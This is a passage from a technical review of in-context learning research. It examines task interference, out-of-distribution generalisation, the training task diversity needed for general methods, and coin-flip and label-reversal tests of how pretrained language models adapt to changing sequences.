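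The paper measures forgetting as the squared change in the prediction, so a positive value does not always mean that the error increased. For example, when the prompt contains task A, then B, then B again, the second block of B lowers the error on B from 0.5 to 0.22, yet the measured forgetting is 0.06.

Li, Ding and Hu also conclude that later tasks cause more forgetting when they resemble the earlier one, and that orthogonal tasks do almost no harm. Their own formula gives the opposite result. For two unit tasks at an angle $\theta$ and many examples, the forgetting of the first is

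$$\frac14\|w_2-w_1\|^2=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2},$$

which is zero for identical tasks and 0.5 for orthogonal ones. The term for similarity enters with a minus sign, which the paper's discussion overlooks.

### Small transformers on five tasks

The same paper tests GPT-2-type transformers, the larger with 12 layers, on five regression tasks in a row. More examples always lowered the error on the first task, but on later tasks the error rose before falling, in one case peaking at three examples per task. Errors were lower when a task resembled earlier ones and higher when the angle between tasks was wider. The models forgot tasks near the start of the prompt the most.

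Li, Ding and Hu attribute the peak to bias growing faster than variance shrinks, and report that it matches their formula. But under their formula, with a few tasks in many dimensions, the error can rise above its one-example level only if the average task predicts the current one worse than zero would, which never happens when the tasks are orthogonal.

Another explanation comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), whose training procedure Li, Ding and Hu followed. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on noiseless linear rules in 20 dimensions, then tested it with noisy labels. Its error peaked at around 20 examples. Plain least squares has the same peak, because it fits the noise exactly when there are as many examples as unknowns. Pairs left over from another task could act as noise in the same way.

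The results for sparse linear rules, in which most weights are zero, fit this explanation well. Each entry in the table below is an error, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest error in the whole test and 1 is the highest. The number in brackets is the prompt length up to that point, counting each query as a pair.

| Examples per task | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 (8) | 0.32 (12) | 0.39 (16) | 0.42 (20) |
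| 5 | 0.26 (12) | 0.39 (18) | 0.37 (24) | 0.35 (30) |
| 7 | 0.29 (16) | 0.36 (24) | 0.32 (32) | 0.33 (40) |
| 9 | 0.30 (20) | 0.30 (30) | 0.32 (40) | 0.85 (50) |
| 11 | 0.28 (24) | 0.30 (36) | 0.77 (48) | 0.91 (60) |
| 13 | 0.25 (28) | 0.71 (42) | 0.87 (56) | 0.92 (70) |
| 19 | 0.23 (40) | 0.86 (60) | 1.00 (80) | 0.99 (100) |

The number of examples per task at the first peak varies between columns, but the total length there is always 16 to 20 pairs. The later jumps all come where the prompt passes 41 pairs, the longest length Garg and colleagues trained on for this kind of rule. The jump on task 5, which the paper presents as proof that old tasks inevitably mislead the model, looks much more like a failure on prompts longer than any the network was trained on.

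The same paper's test with small neural networks as the rules gives better evidence for interference. Garg and colleagues used training prompts of up to 101 pairs for these rules, so the test prompts were no longer than those seen in training. The rescaled error on task 1 fell from 0.53 to 0 as examples were added, while on task 5 it rose from 0.72 to above 0.9 and stayed there.

Rød and colleagues kept all their prompts within 41 pairs, so length cannot explain their results either. Each prompt held up to 20 pairs from a linear rule in two dimensions, then up to 20 from a quadratic one. Without the linear pairs, three quadratic examples were usually enough to bring the error close to zero. Each added linear pair generally made the quadratic predictions worse, and each further quadratic pair helped less than the one before. Networks trained on linear rules first and then only on quadratic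 ones recovered fastest after the switch to quadratic pairs, but they did markedly worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear. Networks trained on a random mixture recovered least after the switch to quadratic pairs.

None of these networks had trained on a prompt with more than one task. Li, Ding and Hu used a single weight vector for each training prompt, according to their appendix. Garg and colleagues drew one function per prompt, and Rød and colleagues deliberately left task switches out of training. The experiments therefore measure how networks trained on single-task prompts perform on an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

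### Sentiment examples followed by news topics

Li, Ding and Hu also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt gave $M$ film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, then $M$ news items labelled with one of four topics, and then a text to classify. A heading before each item named its task. The table compares accuracy on this prompt with a baseline for the same $M$.

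| Examples per task | Topic, baseline | Topic, after sentiment examples | Sentiment, baseline | Sentiment, after topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.580 | 0.934 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.938 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.948 | 0.496 |
| 19 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.536 |

In the topic results, accuracy is lower on the mixed prompt than on the baseline, but the gap shrinks with more examples. It closed by 17 points, of which 10 came from higher accuracy on the mixed prompt and the rest from a fall in the baseline, from 0.736 to 0.668.

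The sentiment results are harder to interpret. The model scored 0.472, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels, and the scoring method is a likely cause. The model wrote free text, and a program searched it for the expected keywords, so an answer such as "Business" to a sentiment question counted as wrong. If the model gave a topic label half the time and otherwise kept its usual accuracy of about 0.93, it would score about 0.47 despite still being able to classify film reviews. Comparing only the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" would test this explanation. If accuracy returned to about 0.93, the examples would have affected only the format of the model's answers.

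The lasting drop does little to confirm Li, Ding and Hu's theorem, though they say the theorem predicts it. The theorem concerns a linear layer that outputs a blend of two numbers, and such a layer has no equivalent of choosing from the wrong list of labels.

### Whether interference is inevitable

According to the paper's abstract, standard attention mechanisms "inevitably induce inter-task interference". The theorem shows this for one linear layer that cannot select what it attends to. Softmax attention can put most of its weight on a few matching tokens, and a deeper network can first work out which examples belong together. In the tests of sudden changes, transformers trained on changing prompts came close to the ideal predictor. They could not have done this if attention always averaged the old rule with the new one.

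Even a single layer can avoid the blend if it has gates like those in *Gating is Weighting*. A gate of zero at the start of the second task would remove the bias of 0.5, but the layer could no longer answer a later question about the first task. Gates that act on each input coordinate separately can let the layer discount part of an old task and keep the rest.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) found that naive in-context learners forgot earlier image-classification tasks. Training networks with a loss that counted performance on both old and new tasks largely solved the problem.

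Pretrained models can also return to an earlier task without any such training. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, gave several models sequences from randomly generated Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. A model had to learn a target chain, read part of a sequence from another chain, and then predict the target chain again. The score is 0 for a uniform guess and 1 for the exact probabilities.

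Llama3-8B scored 0.78 on chains with eight states after it was given five blocks of 100 target states, with 200 states from other chains in between. After another 600 interfering states, it scored 0.79. Mamba, which is related to gated linear attention, went from 0.75 to 0.73, with a dip to 0.61 in between.

The models did worse when the same 500 target states came in one unbroken block. Their scores dropped sharply as soon as the other chain began and then declined only a little. An equal-weight average of the examples would change more gradually, with the target's share falling steadily from 83% after 100 intervening states to 45% after 600. The sudden drop suggests that the models switched to the new chain rather than blending the two.

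Kang and colleagues put a label in front of each block to mark it as the target task or as interference. Scores were lower without the labels, most of all for the spaced blocks. Much of the model's recall therefore depends on identifying which task the question belongs to, and users who change the subject seldom supply such a label.

### Task switches in chat histories

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, ran this kind of test in conversations. Each conversation history had six turns on one task, with the correct answers filled in as the model's replies, and the next question came from another task. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, relative to asking them with no history.

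| Task in the history | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| News summaries | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Film-review sentiment | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |

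Most task switches lowered performance, but some of the margins of error are as large as the effects. Mistral did better after sentiment questions than with no history. When film-review sentiment was the final task, nine of the twelve changes after a switch were within 1.5%. The largest loss was 5.3%, for Llama after algebra.

Gupta and colleagues tried to find what predicts which task switches hurt performance. The length of the answers in the history did not predict it, and the distance between tasks, as rated by other language models, predicted it only weakly. In the linear layer, the distance between tasks determines the whole bias, so something else evidently affects chat models as well. Gupta and colleagues think much depends on the particular model.

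They also propose a measure that needs no correct answers. It is how much the history lowers the probability of the reply the model would have given without it. The influence that the measure detects may be harmless. For example, Llama's highest value on the algebra questions, 31.5, came from a history of algebra questions, so the task had not switched, and accuracy hardly changed.

The choice of baseline can determine whether switching tasks appears to help or hurt. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a switched history with a history from the same task, whereas Gupta and colleagues compare it with an empty one. Relative to an empty history, Mistral's accuracy on algebra rose by 12% after sentiment questions and by 33% after algebra questions. Relative to the same-task history, the same switch therefore lowers accuracy by about 16%. The empty history suits someone deciding whether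 to start a new chat. The same-task history isolates the switch, but the measured drop also reflects the switched history's lack of relevant examples.

Comparing against a same-task history also helps separate the effect of switching tasks from the effect of prompt length. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models were roughly 60% accurate over the first five turns and about 10% accurate after the twentieth. Accuracy also fell in dialogues where the task never changed, and this decline hid the effect of the scheduled task changes in the others.

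The models in the study by Gupta and colleagues are several generations old, and Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to current systems. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) tests newer models, including closed and reasoning models, on the selection step. At each turn, the model has to detect whether the user has changed the subject and list the earlier turns that still matter. Open-weight models tended to be "sticky", and closed models did better. The test does not score the replies that follow, and a model that picks the right turns when asked may still be influenced by the others when it answers.

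## Test inputs and tasks far from the training data

In most of the synthetic tests so far, the rule introduced partway through a prompt came from the same distribution as the one it replaced. Real prompts also shift to material that was rare or absent in training. Sometimes only the inputs are new, as when translation examples go from groceries to maritime law. Sometimes the rule is new but of a known type, such as translation into a language that was rare in training. Sometimes the type of rule is itself unfamiliar, such as an invented code. A model can handle one of these changes and fail on another, so testers should make them one at a time.

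### New inputs under the same rule

The layer of linear attention in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* fails when the inputs change because its weights store a matrix close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, the inverse of the training covariance. If the inputs in a long test prompt have covariance $\Lambda'$ instead, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches $\Lambda'w$, and the prediction approaches

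$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'\,w.$$

The matrices cancel only if $\Lambda'=\Lambda$. The layer never measures the covariance of the prompt in front of it.

If one-dimensional inputs have variance 1 in training and variance 4 in the test, and the labels still follow $y=wx$, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches $4w$ as examples are added. The stored inverse is still 1, so the layer's prediction approaches $4wx_{\text{query}}$, four times the correct value, and adding examples doesn't correct the error. The squared error is nine times the variance of the labels, whereas always predicting zero would give an error equal to that variance. Least squares would recover $w$ because it divides by the average of $x_i^2$ in the prompt, which is also 4.

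An unusual query does much less harm. If the examples keep their training covariance and only the query comes from a different distribution, the matrices still cancel in a long prompt.

The inputs can also shift partway through the prompt. With 900 examples of variance 1 followed by 100 of variance 4, the average is $1.3w$ and every prediction is 30% too large. The rule stayed the same throughout, but someone who saw only the rising error might think the model had failed to follow a new rule.

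Training on varied inputs does not enable a single linear layer to adjust to each prompt's input variance. Suppose each training prompt has its own input variance $\lambda$, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer can still store only one number for all prompts, and with long prompts the best choice is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]=2/6=1/3$. Its predictions are then $\lambda/3$ times the correct value. They are within a third of the correct value only when $\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, which is true of about 12% of training prompts.

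Larger, nonlinear transformers did better in the same paper. These were GPT-2-type models trained on 20-dimensional regression, some with a fixed input covariance and some with random ones. The models trained on a fixed covariance handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the test variances were four or nine times as large. Those trained on random covariances did better at high variance, but were still less accurate than least squares at nine times the training variance.

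In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the inputs changed. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training had too little variety. Their own experiments with more varied inputs showed a noisy transition in the model's performance.

### How many training tasks a general method needs

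How well a model handles a new rule depends largely on whether it has learned a general method for finding rules or only the specific rules it trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) distinguished these two cases in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew $M$ eight-dimensional weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution, built every training prompt from one of them, and tested the model on new vectors from the same distribution. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$ in the labels.

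The ideal predictor for such training data uses a menu, by Bayesian model averaging over the training vectors:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\langle w^{(i)},x_j\rangle\big)^2\Big).$$

The ideal predictor for new vectors is ridge regression, which estimates the rule directly.

A predictor limited to a menu of slopes can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose the menu has only two slopes, $+1$ and $-1$, the inputs are all $+1$ or $-1$, and the true slope is 0.2. With the same noise as above, each example favours $+1$ by 1.6 nats on average. After ten examples, the predictor is usually close to certain that the slope is $+1$, and further examples from the same rule won't correct the error.

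With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers followed the menu predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training changed at a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Below it, training longer on the same tasks brought the model closer to the menu predictor. Above it, the model moved closer to ridge regression instead, even though the menu predictor would still have given a lower training loss.

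A model that generalises in this way therefore does so by departing from the ideal predictor for its training sequences. For sudden changes, the aim was to match that predictor, but a perfect match can be a disadvantage on prompts from outside the training sequences.

The threshold varies with the model and its training. More layers, wider embeddings and more input dimensions raised it, while a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. In a smaller transformer, it was around 2,900 tasks. In the linear attention layer that Lu and colleagues analysed, it equalled the input dimension, perhaps because a single linear layer has so little capacity to store a list of tasks. Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) lowered the threshold in *Temporal Task Diversity* by changing the list of tasks during training, though each prompt still followed one fixed task.

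### How different the training tasks must be

Many tasks may still cover only a small range. Goddard and colleagues controlled that range by drawing ten-dimensional unit weight vectors from within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. These vectors form a cap on a sphere, and at 180° the cap is the whole sphere. They trained transformers on caps from 15° to 180° and tested each one on tasks in all directions, with 50 examples per prompt.

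Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks from inside the cap. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the centre. The ideal predictor for a 120° cap can't do this. For the task directly opposite the centre, it would use the nearest training task, 60° away, and its squared error would be $2-2\cos60^\circ=1$, the same as for predicting zero.

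In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the untrained region is small. But the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. It was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers. Label noise and a classification version of the task each moved it to about 135°. For small nonlinear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the parameters.

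They also trained 480 models, varying the cap size and using between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Models trained on few tasks mostly failed on new ones. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap did well on new tasks inside that cap, but doing well outside the training cap required both a wide cap and many tasks.

With few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely tasks. This can mislead a tester, since a model that improves steeply over the first few examples of a familiar task may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

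### Rules built from familiar parts

For linear attention, theory gives a sharp boundary. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, consider training tasks from several separate subspaces. In a 20-dimensional example, half the tasks might use only the first five input coordinates and the other half only the next five. No training task uses both sets, but the trained layer can still learn one that does. In the limit of long training and test prompts, its prediction becomes

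$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top P\,w,$$

where $P$ keeps the part of $w$ that lies in the span of all the training tasks, meaning everything that can be made by adding multiples of them, and deletes the rest. A blend of the first ten coordinates passes through unchanged. A task that depends on the eleventh loses that part, however many examples the prompt contains.

If the new tasks tilt out of a $q$-dimensional span by an angle $\theta$, the error approaches

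$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

Without noise, the variance of the labels is $q$, so a tilt of 30° leaves a quarter of it unexplained and a tilt of 90° leaves all of it. Results from GPT-2-type models closely matched these predictions. A study by Hill and colleagues, which Goddard and colleagues cite, also found that transformers fail on tasks at right angles to those in training.

Prompt length matters even inside the span. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for two five-dimensional subspaces. If the labels have variance 5 and no noise, 540 examples in each training and test prompt are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A test on a short prompt could therefore show a large error on a rule that the layer would learn from a longer one.

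The 2026 paper offers the span as an explanation of why in-context learning appears to work beyond its training distribution. But the span isn't enough for a softmax transformer to generalize. The models trained on caps below 120° failed outside them, even though a 15° cap already contains ten independent directions and so spans the whole space. The difference may be that in the subspace experiments every rule was as common in training as its exact opposite, while a narrow cap contains no opposites. A deep transformer can learn to rely on this imbalance, but a single linear layer can't represent it.

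### Rules of an unfamiliar kind

When a transformer sees examples of a rule from outside the families it was trained on, it often behaves as if the rule came from one of those families. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2-type models on linear rules, quadratic rules and small neural networks, then gave each model examples from the other families. With enough examples, each model had about the same error as a function from its own training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

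The best linear fit can be useless for their quadratic rules, which have the form $y=\sum_i w_ix_i^2$. For Gaussian inputs centred on zero, $x_i^2$ is uncorrelated with every $x_j$, so no linear rule predicts better than always guessing zero. A transformer that still fits a linear rule gains nothing from the examples, and may do worse than guessing zero when it has few of them. The models trained on linear and quadratic rules did have an error peak at 20 examples, one per input dimension, when the test rule came from another family. The same peak appeared in some of the prompts that mixed several tasks.

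Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on two families of linear rules, one using all 20 coordinates and the other only two. It did nearly as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to rules outside every training family, such as cubic functions. On these, a model trained on linear rules, quadratic rules and small networks did about as well as the best of three models each trained on just one of those families.

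A model that can choose among the function families it was trained on can't necessarily combine them. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and sinusoids, and it fitted either one well. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a sinusoid, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated and erratic otherwise. It also failed on sinusoids with frequencies so high or low that they rarely appeared in training.

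The span experiments seem to contradict this. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model on three cosine functions, with only one in each prompt, and it had low error on sums of all three. This is probably because the three functions were fixed, so the model only had to find their coefficients, and a sum just has more of them. In the other experiment the frequency varied too, and finding an unknown frequency is not a linear problem. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests checking whether a new rule is a sum of fixed parts that training covered before concluding that a model can't learn it.

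### New labels and new rules in language models

Nobody can list all the tasks a pretrained language model saw in training, so a tester has to build one that is almost certainly new. Testers often do this by replacing meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Language models often pass this test, but according to Wang and colleagues it shows less than it seems to, because the model can judge sentiment as usual, find an earlier example with the same sentiment, and copy its label.

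They built a synthetic version to check this. Each label depended on a linear score of the input and on an offset. The offset stayed fixed within the prompt and determined which tokens served as labels. A transformer trained on a wide enough range of offsets could use label tokens that were absent from its training. This did not show that it could learn an unfamiliar rule, because when the score became quadratic, more variety in the training labels no longer helped, even though the correct label appeared in the context.

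Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, showed a similar pattern on a harder test. Wang and colleagues sampled word vectors from the model and used a random linear rule to assign each word to one of ten label words. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but it did far better when it only had to find a repeated word and copy what followed.

The difficulty of the task may also explain the low score. Llama-3-8B's word vectors have 4,096 components, and a random linear rule in that many dimensions generally takes thousands of examples to learn. Wang and colleagues report that a GPT-2-type model trained specifically on the task could do it, but that rules out difficulty as the explanation only if the smaller model was given vectors of the same size and a similar number of examples.

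Another test is easier to interpret. The correct answer was a familiar one, such as the antonym of the question word, but with its letters reversed. Llama-3-8B more often reversed the question word itself. Reversing a given word is the more common task, and the model defaulted to it even though the examples showed a different one.

Results for 2024 models with eight billion parameters are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail such tests, but the method still applies. A tester should keep the labels ordinary and change the rule, then compare the model's answers with those the nearest familiar rule would give.

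### How a few examples can raise the error

Falling back on the nearest familiar task also explains why a few examples can be worse than none. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) replace the menu of tasks with groups, each made up of similar rules around a central one. For an ideal predictor trained on such data, the examples in the prompt change how much weight each group gets and move the estimate within each group towards the prompt's rule. Lin and Lee call the first effect task retrieval and the second task learning.

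The two-slope example can show both. Let the groups centre on $+1$ and $-1$, with a variance of $\tau^2=0.01$ within each. Write $s$ for the average of $x_iy_i$ over $n$ examples, and $v=\sigma^2/n$ for the variance that noise gives it. The ideal estimate of the slope is then

$$\hat w=\frac{v\,\tanh\!\big(s/(\tau^2+v)\big)+\tau^2 s}{\tau^2+v}.$$

The first term in the numerator pulls the estimate towards one of the familiar slopes and dominates when $n$ is small. As $n$ grows, $v$ shrinks and the estimate approaches $s$. The table gives the results for a true slope of 0.2, assuming the noise cancels so that $s=0.2$ throughout.

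| Examples | Two fixed slopes: estimate | Squared error | Two groups of slopes: estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Three examples raise the error more than tenfold, because they lead a predictor to retrieve the group around $+1$. The predictor with groups needs about 75 examples to return to the error it had with none, and the one with two fixed slopes never does. The starting error is low only because the true slope happens to be near the average of the two groups, just as even odds happened to be right for the fair coin in the bag.

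Earlier studies of language models, including the GPT-3 paper, reported errors that rise and then fall as the prompt gains examples. Lin and Lee offer wrong retrieval as a plausible explanation. Their theory also predicts that errors will fall and then rise when the examples have wrong labels. A few such examples can help the model identify the right familiar task, but with many it starts to learn the wrong labels. They observed this later rise in errors in several language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Previous work that concluded random labels do little harm had tested only small numbers of examples.

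Inputs can trigger the wrong retrieval too. In this theory, each group of tasks has its own typical inputs, so the inputs are evidence about the task even without labels. Suppose maritime documents in the training data usually came with summaries. A model given maritime text might then start summarising, even though the examples in the prompt still show translation. This retrieval error can look like a failure to follow the rule, but a tester can tell them apart by adding more examples with the new inputs. The error should eventually fall if retrieval was the problem, whereas it would not fall in the linear layer with the wrong stored covariance.

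### Prompts longer than those in training

A prompt can also fall outside the training range by being too long. The GPT-2-type models in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* were trained on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Their error rose sharply once the test prompt was longer than the training prompts, whether the input covariance was fixed or random. The increase was smaller for inputs with higher variance, which the paper can't explain.

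The linear layer's formula has no such spike. A likely cause in the larger models is that GPT-2 learns a separate signal for each position, so training never adjusted the signals for positions beyond the training length. The transformers in the coin experiments also got worse just past their training length, even on a coin that never changed.

These are small models trained on short prompts, so the length at which they fail can't be used to predict when a commercial chatbot would. But their failures show that adding examples can itself cause errors, even though it gives the model more evidence. A tester who adds examples from before a change, to see whether they still affect the model's answers, therefore needs a baseline prompt of the same length in which nothing changes. Only the error above that baseline can be attributed to the change.

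## Test pretrained language models on sequences that change

Researchers can't write down the training distribution of a model trained on web text, so they can't compute its ideal predictor. They can still give the model a sequence from a known source, with a known change in it, and check which simple predictor its answers resemble.

### Checking whether order matters to the model

One test needs no knowledge of the training data and no change in the prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ask whether a model treats its examples as exchangeable. Suppose the prompt lists 50 flips with 35 heads. A predictor for one coin of unknown bias gives heads a probability of 36/52. Now let it draw a flip from its own prediction and add that flip to the prompt. The next prediction is 37/53 after heads and 36/53 after tails, and the average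 is

$$\frac{36}{52}\cdot\frac{37}{53}+\frac{16}{52}\cdot\frac{36}{53}=\frac{36}{52}.$$

The invented flip contains no new information about the coin, so on average it leaves the prediction where it was. In general,

$$p_M(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p_M(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for all }k,$$

where the right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. This is the martingale property. Every exchangeable predictor has it, so a clear violation rules out exchangeability.

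Falck and colleagues had models continue a list of coin flips many times. They checked whether the average flip was the same early and late in the continuations, and whether a flip was as strongly correlated with the next flip as with later ones. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 real flips, the models mostly passed on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failed more often on continuations of 100. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test.

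Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off task at each step, it does so at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and in 63% of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues make this point and concentrate on short continuations.

Their conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian applies only to Bayesian inference that assumes exchangeable data. For the machine that swaps its 90% and 10% coins with probability 1/100, an ideal predictor that is 99% sure of the heads-heavy coin gives heads a probability of 0.88 on the next flip, 0.74 on the 25th and 0.55 on the 100th, because a swap becomes more likely as time passes. This predictor is fully Bayesian but should fail the test. A language model trained on text that changes topic might fail for the same reason, or because it continues lists badly. Drift towards the average of the plausible coins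 is consistent with the model allowing for change, but drift towards endless heads is not.

A pass is also less informative than it looks. Consider a predictor that applies a forgetting factor $\gamma$ to its counts before adding each flip. If its discounted count of heads is $a$ out of a total $S$, it predicts $a/S$, and after one invented flip its average prediction is

$$\frac{\gamma a+a/S}{\gamma S+1}=\frac{a}{S}.$$

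It passes both checks exactly, although it depends heavily on order. A third check in the paper, which measures whether the spread between continuations narrows as the prompt gains real examples, could detect this. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread narrowed more slowly than it would for a Bayesian predictor. Forgetting could explain that, but so could other kinds of inefficiency. Changing the coin partway through the sequence would test for forgetting directly.

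### How many coin flips a model remembers

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open-weight models on coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They took each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words made little difference to models without instruction tuning, which mostly stayed at 60–80% heads. Showing flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities, but even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias.

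In the changing trial, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Plain counting did not match the models' predictions, but counting with a discount $\gamma$, as in the formula above, matched some of them almost perfectly. In a long sequence, the weights of all past flips add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the effective number of flips remembered. The last column gives the number of flips it takes for a past flip's weight to halve. After the switch, the average discounted prediction takes the same number of flips to return to even odds.

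| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Flips remembered | Flips to lose half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 7.4 |

Plain counting, which assumes one coin, would need 50 flips to get back to even odds, so all these models adapt much faster. For this sequence, a constant discount of about 0.89 minimizes the average squared error in the estimated bias, and the values for Phi-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct are close to that. A discount below about 0.5 adapts so fast that it does worse than ignoring the flips and always predicting even odds, because it relies mostly on the last one or two flips, which give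 very little information about a 75% coin.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory. Gemma and Llama fit that pattern, but Mistral shows the opposite, and three pairs are too few to settle the question. The trial also starts with a coin close to the models' built-in preference for heads, so a model that had learnt nothing from the first 50 flips could still look accurate. Running the coins in the opposite order would reveal this. Because the coin switches only once, always at the same point, the fit can't show whether a model would lengthen its memory on a steadier coin.

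A model's total attention to a stretch of flips was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its estimate, so attention weights can't replace measuring the discount from the model's predictions.

### Labels and rules that reverse

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found the same preference for recent evidence in text classification. They gave Llama and Falcon models prompts of labelled examples, such as film reviews, in which the meanings of the labels changed. Some prompts went from normal to swapped labels, some went the other way, and some alternated at every example. A predictor that ignored order would make the same predictions for all three once a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and swapped examples. The models' predictions mostly followed whichever rule came last, and they began to shift right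 after the switch.

Swapped labels were also harder for the models when the prompt used them from the start. Even with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, predictions usually stayed less certain than with normal labels. A model that seems to recover only partly after a switch to swapped labels may therefore have recovered as much as it ever would, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that uses swapped labels throughout.

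Psychologists study rule changes with the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people infer from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most models found the first rule faster than people. But the models' later errors came mainly from applying an old rule, while people mostly made other kinds of errors. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that extra turns under a new rule did not raise accuracy or reduce old-rule errors. Accuracy also fell over the whole dialogue, so the length of the prompt may have hidden some recovery after the rule changed.

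Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, asked whether one contradiction is enough for a language model to reverse a whole rule. Each of four made-up words, such as "baf", had a correct answer, left or right. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four answers swapped without notice. Almost everyone gets the first trial after a swap wrong, but that error reveals the swap. Someone who has learned that the answers swap together will then get the other three words right straight away, while someone who learns each word separately will get them wrong.

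Eleven Llama and Qwen base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, averaged 45% on the next word to appear for the first time after a swap. After fine-tuning on other sequences of this kind, they averaged 77%. The share of sessions in which they performed clearly above chance on that trial rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. Training on the right kind of change made a large difference, as it did for the small transformers trained on changing coins.

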